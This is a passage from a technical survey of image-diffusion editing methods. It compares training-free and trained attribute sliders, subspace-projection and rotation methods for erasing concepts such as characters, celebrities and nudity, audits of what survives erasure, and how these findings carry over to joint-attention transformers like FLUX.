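*FreeSliders* (Ezra, Zisling and colleagues, 2025) leaves both the text and the weights unchanged. After some initial steps with the ordinary prompt, it computes the training target of Concept Sliders at each remaining step and uses that as the noise prediction. This needs no training, but each picture took 9.5 seconds, compared with 6.5 seconds for a trained slider. Training the slider took 22 minutes, so a trained slider saves time overall only after about 440 pictures. Gandikota and colleagues had tested a similar baseline, which added prompts after the first steps, and found it worse than their trained sliders.

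Ezra and colleagues compared the methods on ten attributes with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They defined a slider's range as the average of two increases in CLIP match, one with the positive prompt as the slider moves from its lowest to its highest setting, and one with the negative prompt as it moves from highest to lowest.

| Method | What it changes | Range | Average LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | Weights | 2.54 | 0.062 |
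| Prompt Sliders | The vector of a new word | 0.08 | 0.065 |
| Text contrast | The text embedding | 0.93 | 0.019 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | Attention maps | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| FreeSliders | Noise predictions | 2.85 | 0.018 |

Concept Sliders had a much larger range than either method based on text vectors. Chiu's team also found that Concept Sliders had a larger range than text vectors on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, but found the reverse on SDXL, so the best place for a direction may depend on the model. SDXL's second, larger text encoder might make its text directions more effective, but neither comparison tests this.

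FreeSliders and Concept Sliders had similar ranges on the benchmark, with a spread of about 0.8 each, but FreeSliders changed the rest of the picture less. Since both aim at the same combination of predictions, the difference suggests that some interference comes from training the adaptor and not from the direction itself.

The choice of strengths mattered more than the choice between Concept Sliders and FreeSliders. Ezra and colleagues developed a procedure that finds the strength beyond which a picture changes more than the attribute gains, then spaces the settings so that the attribute changes evenly. It raised the overall score from 2.26 to 3.11 for Concept Sliders and from 3.04 to 3.56 for FreeSliders. With tuned strengths, the methods differed by only 0.45, about half of what Concept Sliders gained from tuning. Differences in the overall score come mostly from range, because the terms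 for smoothness and LPIPS vary little between methods.

The costs of the methods differ more clearly than their results:

| Method | Preparation for one attribute | Extra time when generating |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 22 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 54 on SDXL | Loading the adaptor |
| Baumann and colleagues, subtraction | A few runs of the text encoder | None |
| Baumann and colleagues, trained | More than 7 hours | None |
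| Text Slider | 9 minutes | Loading the adaptor |
| Ekin and Gandelsman | 69 seconds | 29 seconds per new prompt |
| FreeSliders | None | 3 seconds per picture |

Different teams measured these times on different equipment, so small differences mean little.

### What a good slider has to do

A user needs an attribute to increase steadily as the slider goes up. Equal moves of the slider should produce equal changes, and the rest of the picture should stay the same. If several sliders are active, each should have the same effect as it does alone. A high CLIP gain at one setting does not establish any of these properties.

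The first two properties are easy to confuse. Suppose three age sliders each have five settings and take a person from 20 to 60. One common measure of steadiness is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the ages with the order of the settings. For evenness, researchers can take the standard deviation of the steps:

| Age at the five settings | Rank correlation | Standard deviation of the steps |
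|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 20, 40, 30, 50, 60 | 0.90 | 12.2 |
| 20, 20, 20, 60, 60 | 0.87 | 17.3 |

The rank correlation is high even for the slider that does nothing until the person suddenly turns 60, and for the one that makes the person younger at one point. The standard deviation has a different weakness, because a slider that never changes anything scores a perfect 0. To avoid this, the SlideBench benchmark in *SliderEdit++* (Zarei, Nag and colleagues, 2026) multiplies its evenness score by how strongly the last picture shows the edit. To measure steadiness, it uses GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge which of two neighbouring pictures shows the edit more strongly.

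Ekin and Gandelsman measure continuity in another way. For each step $i$, let $p_i$ be its share of the total change in the attribute and $q_i$ its share of the total visual change, measured by LPIPS. Their measure is

$$\text{MID} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

and lower is better. If two steps contribute 10% and 90% of the attribute's change but half of the visual change each, MID is 0.4. However, a slider that changes both the attribute and the picture in one sudden jump has a MID of 0. So MID measures whether the attribute and the picture change together, not whether the slider moves evenly. It also ignores the sign of each change, so it doesn't penalise a step in the wrong direction.

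On FLUX.1-dev, the text directions, which take about a minute to compute, scored almost the same as Concept Sliders, which are trained weight changes. The text directions had an edit score of 0.38 and a MID of 0.39 (lower is better), compared with 0.36 and 0.41 for Concept Sliders. FluxSpace, which changes activations inside FLUX, had the best MID at 0.33, but its edit score was 0.15 and its edits were often barely visible.

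### Training on measurements instead of words

All these methods define the attribute with words. Chen, Wei and Yin (2026), in *Measured Sliders*, define it with a formula computed from the picture's pixels. For lighting direction, the formula is

$$M_L = \text{mean brightness of the right half} - \text{mean brightness of the left half}$$

They also use formulas for overall brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint. Training works as follows:

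1. Add a rank-4 adaptor for each attribute to the frozen model.
2. Pick one attribute and a strength, and let the model estimate the finished picture with and without the adaptor.
3. Convert both estimates into small previews and compute all the measurements.
4. Adjust the adaptor so that the chosen measurement changes by the requested amount and the others stay the same.

The last step penalises interference directly, unlike the preservation prompts in Concept Sliders. In a separate test, this penalty cut the largest unwanted change by more than half.

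Chen and colleagues tested lighting direction on 553 prompts at five settings each. They counted a sweep as monotone if its rank correlation was above 0.8, which allows one pair of neighbours to be in the wrong order. Effect and drift are fractions of the natural range, the difference between the 5th and 95th percentiles in ordinary pictures. Drift is the largest change in any other measurement.

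| Method on SDXL | Effect | Drift | Monotone sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.039 | 0.085 | 33.5% |
| Baumann and colleagues, subtraction | 0.106 | 0.214 | 18.4% |
| Baumann and colleagues, trained | 0.101 | 0.254 | 24.6% |
| FreeSliders | 0.026 | 0.053 | 26.2% |
| Text Slider | 0.020 | 0.037 | 21.3% |
| Measured Sliders | 0.153 | 0.087 | 98.9% |

The older methods had almost no control over lighting direction. Even the 33.5% for Concept Sliders may partly be luck, because any gradual change tends to brighten one side of a picture more than the other, and that side will be the requested one about half the time. The average rank correlation was only 0.12. Measured Sliders nearly always moved the light the right way, but by only 15% of the natural range on average.

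The test strongly favours the new method. Chen and colleagues chose the attribute and trained their slider on the same quantity they used for scoring. Lighting direction is also hard to specify in text, because the model may not reliably connect "left" and "right" with sides of a picture. A slider that made the light appear to come from the right, without changing the average brightness of the two halves, would score badly.

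The results on FLUX.1-dev support this explanation. FreeSliders produced monotone sweeps for 98.2% of prompts, compared with 99.8% for Measured Sliders. So directions defined by words can control lighting very well if the model maps those words to the right lighting.

Chen and colleagues also trained the same adaptor on FLUX with a text-based target instead of the measurements. The share of monotone sweeps fell to 9.6%, although the architecture, data and number of training steps were the same. The text-trained adaptor had almost no effect (0.010), so it might have done better with longer training or a higher strength. Still, the comparison shows that directions in the same weights can perform very differently depending on how they were trained.

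Results for the other attributes were more mixed. The table shows selectivity, the effect divided by the drift. For example, a brightness slider that covers 0.6 of the natural range of brightness and shifts contrast by 0.2 of its range has a selectivity of 3.

| Method on SDXL | Brightness | Saturation | Warmth | Contrast | Tint | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.47 | 1.19 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
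| Baumann and colleagues | 2.18 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.17 |
| Text Slider | 1.81 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| FreeSliders | 1.41 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 0.86 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| Measured Sliders | 4.62 | 0.97 | 1.79 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 2.59 |

Measured Sliders performed far better than the other methods on brightness and contrast, but it came last on saturation and did worse than FreeSliders on tint. Among the methods that define attributes with words, FreeSliders had the best average and Concept Sliders the worst, so changing the image network's weights gave no general advantage in this test. The test used only six kinds of scene and mostly two seeds, so small differences are not meaningful.

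These attributes also suit simple formulas, whereas nobody has a short formula for age or Van Gogh's style. A formula that relied on an image-recognition network could reward pictures that fool the network. Some simple measurements also failed, including sharpness. The small previews didn't preserve it, and the sharpness slider tended to move in the wrong direction. Chen and colleagues had predicted this failure before training by comparing the preview's error with the natural variation in sharpness.

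When they combined two or three sliders, the direction of each change was much easier to control than its size and side effects. Every active attribute moved the right way in 96.7% of pictures with two sliders and 86.1% with three, compared with 25% and 12.5% by chance. Only 45.2% and 15.1% also kept each effect close to the requested size and the rest of the picture nearly the same.

Researchers also need to match sliders' strengths before comparing them. When Chen and colleagues applied the same coefficient to their five sliders, the effects differed by a factor of up to 63. They then chose each slider's maximum from its measured effect on four other scenes, which reduced the factor to 2.2. Comparisons that set two methods to the same nominal strength, or to their default strengths, can therefore be misleading.

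### Controlling the strength of an edit

Many newer models edit an existing picture according to an instruction such as "make the person old". The user then wants to choose how strong the edit is.

SliderEdit, an earlier method by some of the researchers behind SliderEdit++, trains one low-rank adaptor for many instructions, so users don't need a separate one for age, hair and weather. At full strength, the adaptor should make the model behave as if the instruction were "keep the image the same". Turning the adaptor down strengthens the edit. But training covers only the two ends of the slider, and the image can change abruptly in between.

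In *Kontinuous Kontext*, Parihar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025) train a model on the steps between a picture and its full edit. They made a full edit of each of 110,000 pictures, used another model to create the intermediate versions, and kept the roughly 65,000 sequences that changed most evenly. A small network uses the instruction and the chosen edit strength to adjust the model's modulation parameters, which scale and shift the text tokens' features.

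They also tried passing the strength to the model as an extra text token, trained on the same kind of data. Their measure of unevenness rose from 0.329 to 1.468, with abrupt jumps between neighbouring settings. This is one of the few tests that changed where the control was applied while keeping most other things the same, and the text embedding was clearly worse. It doesn't rule out text directions such as age, because adding a new token is different from moving an existing one along a line. Parihar and colleagues also report that their edits on 11 attributes were smoother than those from Concept Sliders (0.098 against 0.143) and followed the instructions better.

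SliderEdit++ keeps SliderEdit's adaptor but adds a penalty for uneven steps. It picks two strengths at random and penalizes the difference between the prediction at the midpoint strength and the average of the two predictions. A second penalty makes a similar comparison on image features, because a small change in the prediction can cause a large visible change. A third limits the size of the weight change.

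On SlideBench's 285 edits, Zarei and colleagues report an overall score of 0.812 for their method, compared with 0.685 for the best existing method, 0.677 for Kontinuous Kontext and 0.651 for the original SliderEdit. Part of this gain comes from a newer editing model. SliderEdit scored 0.721 with that model but without the new penalties.

A baseline called TextSteer, apparently Ekin and Gandelsman's method, came last with 0.569. In Ekin and Gandelsman's test, their method had a better (lower) MID than SliderEdit, 0.42 against 0.50, but a lower edit score, 0.63 against 0.75. The two benchmarks use different edits and measures, and each paper's method scores better than SliderEdit on that paper's measure of continuity.

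Blending the predictions made with and without the instruction, which is close to what FreeSliders does, was no smoother than SliderEdit on SlideBench (0.669 against 0.679 for evenness). Zarei and colleagues describe such blending as smooth almost by construction. The blend is linear in the strength at each denoising step, but each step changes the input to the next, so the final images may not change evenly with strength.

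## How is a concept removed through its subspace, and how much of it remains?

A user can turn a slider back up, so a developer who has to remove a copyrighted character or a celebrity's face needs a change that holds for every prompt and doesn't affect the model's other images. One way is to find the concept's direction or subspace in the cross-attention layers and delete it.

### Deleting a direction

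Let $u$ be a vector of length 1 that points along the concept. The projection onto it is $P = uu^\top$, and multiplying any vector $v$ by $I - P$ deletes the part of $v$ that lies along $u$:

$$(I - P)v = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

For a subspace, $P$ is the sum of the projections onto several perpendicular directions.

In the example with two neurons, removing Van Gogh's direction also weakened "night", and the same can happen to characters that look alike. Suppose a token's value has two numbers, the first for "cartoon" and the second for features that only Snoopy has. Let Snoopy be (0.6, 0.8) and Mickey Mouse (1, 0). Then

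$$I - P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix}$$

Snoopy becomes (0, 0), as intended. But Mickey becomes (0.64, −0.48), so he loses about a third of his "cartoon" component and his Snoopy component becomes negative.

Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, delete directions from the outputs of cross-attention layers. They generate pictures from pairs of prompts, such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man", and average each layer's outputs over the image positions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector $s$. Each layer and denoising step has its own. When the model generates a new picture, each output $c$ becomes

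$$c' = c - \beta\,(s \cdot c)\,s = (I - \beta ss^\top)\,c$$

If an output contains 3 units of the concept, $\beta = 0.5$ leaves 1.5 units, $\beta = 1$ leaves none and $\beta = 2$ leaves −3. One version of the method changes only the positions where $s \cdot c$ is positive, so it affects the rest of the picture less. In an example from SDXL, $s \cdot c$ for Snoopy was high where the model drew Snoopy and low everywhere in pictures of Pikachu and a dog.

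### Protecting concepts that overlap

AdaVD, another 2025 method, changes the tokens' value vectors instead of the layer's outputs. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, give its formula as

$$v' = v - \delta\,\frac{t \cdot v}{t \cdot t}\,t$$

where $t$ is the value that the unwanted concept produces at the same token position. The factor $\delta$ is a gate that stays near zero unless $v$ and $t$ point in similar directions. In the example, the cosine between Mickey and Snoopy is 0.6, so a gate that opens sharply at 0.8 would leave Mickey almost unchanged. Once the gate opens for a concept, though, it loses everything it shares with Snoopy.

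Upman and colleagues' own method, CARE, keeps the gate but corrects the direction. It records the values $b_1, \dots, b_M$ of a few concepts to keep (six by default), and computes

$$d = \Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m b_m b_m^\top + \gamma I\Big)^{-1} t$$

It then removes the component along $d$ instead of along $t$. The matrix in brackets is large along directions that the kept concepts use, so its inverse shrinks those parts of $t$. With Mickey as the only kept concept and $\gamma = 0.5$, the matrix has 1.5 and 0.5 on its diagonal, and $d$ is (0.4, 1.6), which points much more towards Snoopy's own features than $t$ = (0.6, 0.8) does. With a very large $\gamma$, CARE reduces to AdaVD. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, $d$ turns towards the part of $t$ that is perpendicular to every kept concept, which is (0, 0.8) in the example.

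PARSE, the method in Saha, Anguluri and Gaur's *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026), searches the text encoder's vocabulary for tokens that push the noise prediction in nearly the same direction as the unwanted concept. It removes only the part of those tokens' directions that is perpendicular to a protected subspace, which represents the rest of the vocabulary. The protected subspace has to leave some directions out. A value vector in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has at most 1,280 numbers, so tens of thousands of protected tokens could otherwise fill the whole space and leave nothing perpendicular to remove.

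### Building the removal into the weights

AdaVD's gate depends on the prompt and CASteer's cut-off depends on the picture, so both methods have to run whenever the model generates an image. A fixed matrix $E$ can instead become part of the weights. A layer's output is an average of values $v_i$ with attention weights $a_i$, and

$$\sum_i a_i E v_i = E\sum_i a_i v_i$$

For given attention weights, multiplying $W_V$ by $E$ therefore has the same effect as multiplying the averaged values by $E$.

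Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, use this in a closed-form edit called CASE:

1. Write six short prompts for the unwanted concept, such as "a photo of Pikachu", and six for each of nine related concepts to keep.
2. Run ten denoising steps from ten random starts for every prompt. Save what each cross-attention layer takes from the text, averaged over image positions.
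3. In each layer, apply singular value decomposition to the 600 vectors for the unwanted concept. Keep the leading directions that together account for 95% of the variance, and let $P_F$ be the projection onto them. Do the same for the concepts to keep, which gives $P_R$.
4. Multiply $W_K$ and $W_V$ by $E = I - P_F(I - P_R)$.

Reading the formula from right to left, $I - P_R$ takes out whatever a vector shares with the kept concepts, $P_F$ finds the unwanted concept in what is left, and $E$ subtracts it. Any vector inside the kept subspace stays exactly the same. But for a vector $f$ in the unwanted concept's subspace, $Ef = P_F P_R f$, so CASE doesn't remove the whole concept if it overlaps with the kept ones. The example shows how the methods divide Snoopy and Mickey, with the gates of AdaVD and CARE fully open:

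| Method | Snoopy, originally (0.6, 0.8) | Mickey, originally (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection or AdaVD | (0, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) |
| CARE with $\gamma = 0.5$ | (0.38, −0.09) | (0.94, −0.24) |
| Perpendicular part only (PARSE) | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) |
| CASE | (0.22, 0.29) | (1, 0) |

Removing only the perpendicular part turns Snoopy into a generic cartoon. CASE leaves a weaker Snoopy, whose vector has the same direction and 36% of its original length.

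The formula also predicts that protecting more concepts will weaken the removal. Moon and colleagues saw this when they removed Pikachu. When they protected no other concepts, Pikachu almost disappeared, but the model also drew other characters much less reliably. As they protected more characters, the model drew those characters more reliably, but Pikachu gradually returned.

An earlier method, CURE, builds a similar operator from text embeddings. To test whether activations are better, Moon and colleagues also ran CASE with text embeddings. The unwanted concept appeared in 39.2% of pictures, compared with 13.9% with activations, while the kept concepts did about equally well (61.3% and 60.6%). They also trained simple classifiers to recognise new descriptions of a concept. These recognised 12% of the descriptions using directions from text embeddings and 64% using directions from activations.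 This is weaker evidence, because the researchers don't report how often the classifiers accepted descriptions of something else.

CASE applies the same $E$ to $W_K$ and $W_V$, but the edit to $W_K$ is harder to justify. The subspaces describe averages of values, and a direction that represents "Pikachu" among the values may not represent anything among the keys. Moon and colleagues did not test a version that changes only $W_V$.

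### Removal with a low-rank adaptor

A projection in the weights is also a low-rank change. With a scale $\alpha$,

$$(I - \alpha uu^\top)W = W - \alpha u\,(u^\top W)$$

This has the form $W + \alpha BA$, with $B = -u$ and $A = u^\top W$, so $BA$ has rank 1. At $\alpha = 0$ the model is unchanged, at $\alpha = 0.5$ half of the direction remains in the matrix's output, and at $\alpha = 1$ none of it does. A developer can raise $\alpha$ gradually and stop when pictures of other things start to get worse, but the concept may still disappear from the picture suddenly.

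Two methods from 2024 train such adaptors. SPM trains a one-dimensional adaptor for each concept. MACE first changes the attention weights with a closed-form edit, then trains a low-rank adaptor for each concept and merges the adaptors into the model. Unlike a merged adaptor, a separate one has a scale that can still be adjusted, but Novello and Tonello point out that anyone who has the files can leave it out.

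Training also takes longer. Upman and colleagues report that removing ten concepts and generating ten pictures takes about 20 hours with SPM, nine minutes with MACE and 22 seconds with AdaVD.

### Rotations and sparse matrices

Sun and colleagues chose to rotate the outputs of the key and value matrices after a small test with pictures of a cat. Halving all the matrices' weights hardly affected the cat, but rotating all the outputs together by a small angle clearly changed what the model drew. Rotating each column separately ruined the picture. The test suggests that direction matters more than length. But a shared rotation should also affect dogs and chairs, and the researchers show only cats.

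Orthogonal Concept Erasure computes the rotation in closed form. The columns of $A$ are the current outputs for the unwanted and kept concepts, and the columns of $B$ are the desired outputs for the same concepts. If the singular value decomposition of $BA^\top$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, the orthogonal matrix that brings $A$ closest to $B$ is $Q = UV^\top$.

A rotation cannot delete anything, because multiplying by $Q^\top$ undoes it. It also preserves angles, so if Mickey's vector stays at (1, 0), Snoopy's must keep its "cartoon" component of 0.6, and only its other component, of length 0.8, can turn in a new direction. The method therefore replaces Snoopy with something equally similar to Mickey.

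To remove many concepts, Sun and colleagues rotate the subspace of all the unwanted names towards that of their replacements, instead of matching each name with its own replacement. They removed 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a face-recognition network to check pictures of these people and of 100 others:

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Other celebrities recognised |
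|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| UCE | 58.7% | 76.8% |
| MACE | 8.0% | 91.6% |
| SPEED | 5.2% | 92.7% |
| Rotation, each name matched separately | 7.6% | 91.4% |
| Rotation of the whole subspace | 3.4% | 94.4% |

The full method had the best results and took 4.3 seconds. UCE did badly, which fits the damage it caused when its developers removed more than about 100 artists. The full method's lead depended on treating the names as a subspace. When Sun and colleagues kept the rotation but matched each name separately, the method did slightly worse than SPEED, a closed-form method that adds a change to the weights and uses projections to protect other concepts.

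Novello and Tonello's method, SPACE, makes the key and value matrices sparse, meaning that most of their entries are zero. It adds a penalty on the size of every weight, $\lambda\sum|w_{ij}|$, to UCE's objective. The new objective no longer has a one-step solution, so SPACE alternates between adjusting the weights to reduce UCE's error and moving each weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.1, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 and one of 0.05 becomes 0. A thousand rounds take less than two minutes and leave 80% to 90% of the weights in SDXL's key and value matrices at zero. The penalty applies to the matrices themselves and not just to the change, so it alters how the model processes every prompt.

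The effect on other concepts can be large. After SPACE removed Van Gogh's style from SDXL, CLIP still recognised it in 72% of pictures, compared with 86% after UCE. But the edit damaged Picasso's style even more, though it was supposed to leave that style alone: recognition fell from 100% to 58%. Recognition of Andy Warhol's style fell from 98% to 74%. SPACE did better with nudity, which appeared in 16 test pictures after the edit, compared with 37 after UCE and 61 from the original SDXL. Making the matrices equally sparse without targeting a concept would show how much of the removal comes from general damage to the model.

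### What happens to the concepts that should stay?

Upman and colleagues compared several ways of removing Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They took the other methods' figures from the AdaVD paper and ran only CARE themselves. A lower CLIP score for Snoopy means better removal. For the other characters, a low FID means that their pictures resemble those of the unedited model, and the CLIP score should stay where it was:

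| Method | Snoopy, CLIP | Mickey, CLIP | Mickey, FID | SpongeBob, CLIP | SpongeBob, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 28.49 | 26.50 | – | 27.30 | – |
| SPM | 23.89 | 26.60 | 33.06 | 27.12 | 34.70 |
| MACE | 20.78 | 22.95 | 118.01 | 23.33 | 111.90 |
| AdaVD | 20.28 | 26.53 | 5.72 | 27.25 | 8.56 |
| CARE | 19.42 | 23.92 | 4.43 | 22.74 | 7.42 |

CARE preserved Mickey and SpongeBob best as measured by FID. Upman and colleagues emphasise this result and treat the CLIP scores of kept characters as secondary. But SpongeBob's CLIP score fell by 4.6 points under CARE, half as much as Snoopy's and more than under MACE. The two results can hardly both be right, since pictures that barely changed should still match their prompts. The figures may contain a mistake, because when CARE removed Snoopy and Mickey together, SpongeBob's CLIP score was 27.24, almost the same as in the unedited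 model.

The results for celebrities are more consistent. When CARE removed Bruce Lee, his CLIP score fell to 18.42, compared with 20.67 for AdaVD, while Tom Cruise's FID improved from 13.11 to 5.89 and his CLIP score barely changed. However, the choice of $\gamma$ was critical. In a smaller test, Bruce Lee's score was 30.01 at $\gamma = 0.1$, which is hardly any removal, and 17.19 at $\gamma = 0.2$. Removal changed abruptly between these two values, although Upman and colleagues describe $\gamma$ as a dial. Protecting celebrities who were too similar to Bruce Lee also weakened his removal, as expected if their values contained much of his.

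Moon and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They removed three concepts from each category, one at a time, and used 10,000 varied prompts per concept to test the removal. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the removed concept, and the percentage in which it found the related concepts that should have stayed:

| Method | Styles, removed | Styles, kept | Characters, removed | Characters, kept | Celebrities, removed | Celebrities, kept |
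|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.5 | 63.6 | 85.5 | 66.3 | 68.5 | 62.1 |
| UCE | 37.2 | 14.0 | 1.1 | 48.2 | 0.2 | 47.4 |
| CURE | 42.7 | 58.7 | 46.3 | 58.3 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| MACE | 18.9 | 45.4 | 2.9 | 33.7 | 0.1 | 34.1 |
| AdaVD | 34.7 | 63.7 | 3.7 | 66.7 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| CASE | 20.7 | 60.1 | 7.7 | 59.8 | 10.2 | 60.7 |

AdaVD was better than CASE at both removing target characters and preserving other concepts. But when prompts were designed to bring removed celebrities back, AdaVD still drew them in 41.6% of pictures, compared with 4.4% for CASE and 45.0% for the unedited model. AdaVD acts only when a token's value resembles the recorded one, so unusual wording may not trigger it.

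CASE had an advantage in the "kept" columns because the nine related concepts in the test were the same nine it was set to protect. Moon and colleagues also removed artists' styles without protecting any others. The CLIP score measuring how well pictures in other styles matched their prompts fell from 25.1 when they removed one style to 19.6 when they removed 100, not far above the 16.3 for the removed styles. CASE still did better than UCE and MACE in this test, but its good results for related concepts depend on someone listing which ones to protect.

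Results from different test sets can't be combined into one ranking. MACE kept other celebrities recognisable in 91.6% of pictures in Sun and colleagues' test but 34.1% in Moon and colleagues' test. Part of the gap comes from the tests themselves, because the unedited models scored 97.5% and 62.1% respectively. The rest could come from the prompts, the choice of celebrities or how the researchers set up MACE.

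### Has the concept gone?

A model that no longer draws Snoopy when asked may still be able to draw him. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways a removal method can work. The first blocks the path from the prompt to the concept, so that "Snoopy" produces a picture of something else. The second makes pictures of the concept less likely in general. If $P(X \mid c)$ is the probability of drawing a picture $X$ of Snoopy for a text input $c$, the first way lowers it for "Snoopy" and similar wordings, while the second, more thorough way lowers it for every $c$.

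Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten kinds of object and three art styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the removed concept in fewer than 5% of pictures for every method. They then tried to bring the concepts back with altered inputs, visual context and changes to the generation process.

UCE behaved as if it had mostly blocked the path to the removed concepts. In the most effective test with altered inputs, those concepts came back in about seven out of ten pictures. They came back in fewer than one in ten for three methods that go further, including one that directly trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. But these three methods also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which the classifier recognised in 52% to 60% of pictures, compared with 75% for UCE.

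No single test was enough, because one of the three methods resisted altered inputs well but did worse when the researchers supplied visual context. Some of the context tests are also hard to interpret. When the model had to complete a partly hidden picture of the concept, the classifier recognised the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, depending on the method, compared with 78% for the unedited model. The classifier scored the whole picture, including the part the researchers had supplied, so a high score does not necessarily mean the edited model could draw the missing part.

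ESD, a method that removes concepts by fine-tuning, has one version that changes only the cross-attention layers and another that trains the U-Net's weights more broadly. With ordinary prompts, both removed the concepts almost completely and preserved unrelated concepts about equally well. But in the more effective of the two tests that altered the inputs, the concepts came back about twice as often when only cross-attention had changed, which suggests that some of the knowledge was outside cross-attention. The difference was much smaller in the other input test and in the test that changed the generation process, so broader training did not make the removal reliable.

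After a UCE edit, another text vector may still produce the old output for an erased name. The same is true after a rotation, which only moves outputs around. A plain projection is stricter because, if $I - P$ is part of $W_V$, no text vector can make the matrix produce an output along the deleted directions.

CASE uses a plain projection for nudity, because Moon and colleagues gave it no related concepts to protect. With ordinary test prompts, the share of pictures containing nudity fell from 37.7% to 1.6%. Four tests that tried to bring nudity back succeeded at rates of 3% to 35%, compared with 43% to 99% for UCE. Deleting a subspace therefore blocked nudity much more effectively than redirecting a name, but the model could still produce it, presumably along directions that the projection had missed. The projection also badly damaged nearby concepts, lowering a score for their preservation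 from 60.9% to 40.2%.

### What remains inside the edited model

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined the models with sparse autoencoders, small networks that split activations into separate features. They trained the autoencoders only on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used them to find features that responded less to a concept after an edit. They then supplied those features to the edited model, without changing its weights or the prompts, and checked whether the concept returned.

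The audit covered six removal methods and 13 concepts. Objects and nudity often came back, particularly after edits to cross-attention, while most styles and copyrighted characters did not. Bicycles returned with every method the researchers could test, and of the four painters' styles, only Seurat's returned often. An equal number of random features rarely had any effect, so recovery depended on which features were chosen. Some pictures that the detectors counted as recoveries showed only an object's texture or parts. The main results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing layers for each combination and reported the one that worked better.

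Shi and colleagues test the edited model by supplying features that contain information from the original model. The test shows that the edited model still responds to this information, but they warn that it doesn't prove the model still stores the concept. A failed test doesn't prove the concept is gone either, since the style of Monet, for example, might return with different features or a stronger signal.

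Even so, the results for objects suggest that much visual knowledge survives. The supplied signal was the same for every prompt and random seed, so it could not contain the layout of any particular picture. When a recognisable bicycle appeared in a new scene, the edited network must have determined the positions of the wheels and frame. UCE changes only the key and value matrices, so this ability must come mostly from the layers it does not change.

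A model trained from the start without bicycles would make a better comparison than random features. If the same signal produced bicycles in that model too, the signal would contain most of what a model needs to draw one. If it produced nothing recognisable, the edited model's bicycles would be strong evidence that the knowledge had stayed in its other layers.

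## Do the findings hold for newer models that merge text and image attention?

Closed-form edits such as UCE rely on a U-Net's keys and values staying fixed for each prompt. In diffusion transformers with joint attention, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX, the text vectors change during image generation.

Some diffusion transformers, including PixArt-α and SANA, still have separate cross-attention layers, so results from them are weak evidence about joint attention.

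### The four parts of joint attention

In a joint-attention block, every text token and every image position has its own query, key and value. The block puts them all into one sequence and computes a single attention matrix, where each row belongs to the token that reads and each column to the token it reads from. The matrix has four parts:

| Reader | Reading from text | Reading from the image |
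|---|---|---|
| Text token | Words exchange information, as in the text encoder | Words take in information about the picture |
| Image position | The prompt influences the picture | Parts of the picture influence one another |

*What Concepts Lie Within?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the part of merged attention where image positions attend to text as the equivalent of cross-attention. The part where image positions attend to each other corresponds to self-attention. A U-Net has no equivalent of the part where text attends to the image.

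Merged attention also divides its weight across both words and image positions. In the toy case, "old" had a score of 1.1 and "man" a score of 0. If two image positions also score 0, "old" gets a weight of 0.5 and the other three get 0.17 each. Lowering the score of "old" to 0 gives all four a weight of 0.25. A third of the weight that "old" loses goes to "man", and the rest goes to the image positions. In FLUX, a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 1,024 image tokens alongside 512 text tokens, so weakening a word may mostly strengthen what is already in the picture.

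Each block adds its attention output to the text vectors, so by the tenth block the vector for "old" depends on the prompt, the noisy picture and the denoising step. A closed-form edit computed from the encoder's vector for "Van Gogh" may therefore not apply to the vectors that later blocks receive.

The first 19 blocks of FLUX have separate weights for text and images, but the other 38 use the same weights for both. If an edit adds $\Delta W$ to a value matrix in one of these later blocks, the value of every image token $x$ also changes by $\Delta W x$. Editing a cross-attention layer in a U-Net has no such direct effect on image tokens.

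### Which blocks control a concept?

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, ranked blocks by how much the words for a concept add to the image features. For image position $i$ and text token $j$, this attention contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^h_{i,j}\, v^h_j\, W^h_O \Big\rVert$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value and $W^h_O$ is the head's output matrix. Unlike an attention map, this measure takes the word's value into account. The method averages it over image positions, prompts and seeds, then picks the $K$ blocks with the highest scores.

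To test the ranking, the researchers gave the chosen blocks a neutral prompt, much as LocoGen does in U-Nets. For "the Batman walking through a desert", the neutral prompt was "a character walking through a desert". In PixArt-α, they only had to swap the input to cross-attention. In FLUX, they ran the model with both prompts and copied the text vectors from the neutral run into the chosen blocks.

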